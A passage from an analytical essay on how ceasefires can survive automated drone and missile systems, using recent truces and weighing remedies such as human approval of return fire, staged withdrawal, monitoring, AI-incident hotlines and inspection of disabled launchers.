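In September 2026 Russia and Ukraine paused attacks on each other's capitals. On 7 September, monitoring channels reported Russian drones flying towards Kyiv, and the city briefly declared an alert, according to *Russian drones fly toward Kyiv amid temporary attack pause on capitals* (Moroziuk, 2026). A drone flying towards one city may turn towards another town, so its direction does not reveal its target. If air defence software counted every approaching drone as a violation and ordered a counterattack, it could end a truce that neither side had broken.

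A smaller truce worked better. In late October Melania Trump, the US first lady, brokered a six-day ceasefire around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town in southern Ukraine, so that civilians could leave and aid could enter. Nobody reported violations in the first 30 hours, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Χωρίς παραβιάσεις η εκεχειρία στο Ολέσκι* (2026).

Both sides continued large drone attacks elsewhere. Russia launched 88 Shahed-type drones in one night (Hodunova (2026), in *Ceasefire in Oleshky enters 30th hour as Russian strikes kill 2*). Russia claimed to have shot down 1,214 Ukrainian drones the following night, and Moscow's mayor said about half of them were heading for the city (Pedler (2026), in *Ukraine and Russia bombard each other as Melania Trump ceasefire holds*).

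The Oleshky truce was a local armistice in the sense of Article 37. A clear boundary is relatively easy to program into a drone, and attacks outside the boundary did not count as violations, so they did not have to lead to retaliation inside it. But a six-day truce around one town is weak evidence of how a truce would work along a whole front.

The two sides also traded accusations over Oleshky. Just before the truce began, Russia's defence ministry claimed that Ukraine had made more than 120 drone attacks on the town (The Yeshiva World's *Russia* (2026)). Afterwards, Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia had used the truce to rotate troops, bring in ammunition and hang more anti-drone nets over its supply roads (Rushton's *Russia exploits ceasefire to mask military movements, General Staff says* (2026)). A halt order only stops weapons from firing, so the ceasefire terms have to cover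 preparations for the next battle separately.

The truce between Israel and Iran on 24 June 2025 nearly failed within hours. Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the ceasefire had begun and sent aircraft to retaliate. Iran denied the accusation. President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and after a call with him, the Israeli prime minister limited the response to one radar site. This was possible because the aircraft had crews who could still receive new orders. Long-range drones without a receiver would have carried out the whole attack.

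### Ways to reduce retaliation

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged withdrawal | Fewer weapons are within range of each other | Long-range drones can still reach |
| Wider self-defence threshold | Weapons need stronger evidence before they fire | They may respond too late to a real attack |
| Human approval of return fire | Someone can check whether the violation was a mistake | The attacker may escape |
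| Shared monitoring | Both sides see the same evidence | Monitors can count attacks but not stop them |
| Hotline | A government can explain a malfunction | The other side may not believe it |
| Inspection of disabled systems | Hidden weapons are harder to keep | Inspectors may learn military secrets |

**Return fire.** Shooting down an incoming missile protects people and usually harms nobody on the other side, so air defences can stay automatic during a truce. Attacks on the batteries that launch the missiles are what drive R up, so any such attack should need a person's approval.

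Eastern Ukraine offers some evidence that armies can follow rules restricting return fire for a while. In July 2020 the parties to the earlier conflict there agreed that troops could return fire against an offensive only on orders from their top command, after trying to settle the matter through a coordination channel. They also banned drone flights and promised to discipline offenders. Recorded violations fell steeply for several months before rising again in 2021. It is unclear how much the rule on return fire contributed to the decline.

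**Self-defence thresholds.** In the earlier example of the air defence battery, the crew should hold fire only if they are more than 95% sure that an object is a friendly aircraft. Suppose that during a truce the aircraft might belong to the other side, and that shooting it down has a 1% chance of restarting a war that would kill 10,000 people. That adds 100 expected deaths to the two on board, and the threshold falls to

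38/(38 + 102) = 27%.

The crew should then hold fire much more readily. But the calculation leaves out the chance that a successful missile attack on the base would also restart the war. Including it would push the threshold for holding fire back up.

**Withdrawal.** Allied orders in August 1945 required Japan to remove all combat units from the first area of occupation by a fixed hour, leaving only police with small arms (Papers Past's *MacArthur's Directives*). Distance gives defenders more time. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 30 minutes to cross a 50-kilometre zone, but less than three minutes to cross one as wide as Korea's. If half the weapons that would respond to a violation move out of range, an R of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and the expected total becomes 2.5 instead of unlimited.

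Both sides have to withdraw in stages that both can check, or the side that moves first will be exposed. They should withdraw the weapons with the fastest automatic responses first, since these give people the least time to correct a mistake.

**Monitoring.** An international mission in eastern Ukraine, which used cameras and its own drones, recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations in 2017. In Lebanon, UN peacekeepers counted over 7,500 airspace violations in the year after Israel and Hezbollah agreed to a truce in November 2024. Accurate counts did not make either truce hold. Monitors are likely to help more when both sides want to stop fighting and need to know whether a particular attack was deliberate.

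**Hotlines.** The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's announcement called these "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's called them AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

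Neither government defined "incident" when it announced the AI channel. An attack by a malfunctioning naval drone could be reported on either line, so officers would need to know in advance which one to use. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular test calls would help, because an officer is more likely to believe a malfunction report from someone who has honestly reported small malfunctions before.

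If it takes five minutes to reach someone on a hotline who can explain an attack, weapons that return fire within 10 seconds will already have fired. A hotline is therefore useful mainly when a human must approve return fire.

**Inspection.** A software report that a weapon is disabled proves little, because the weapon's owner controls the software. Inspectors can instead check physical measures, such as whether batteries have been removed and warheads stored in sealed containers at another site. Suppose one side declares 100 launchers disabled but secretly keeps five of them ready. If inspectors choose 20 at random, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. Repeating the inspection each month with a new random sample makes cheating riskier, but inspectors can check only the launchers they know about.
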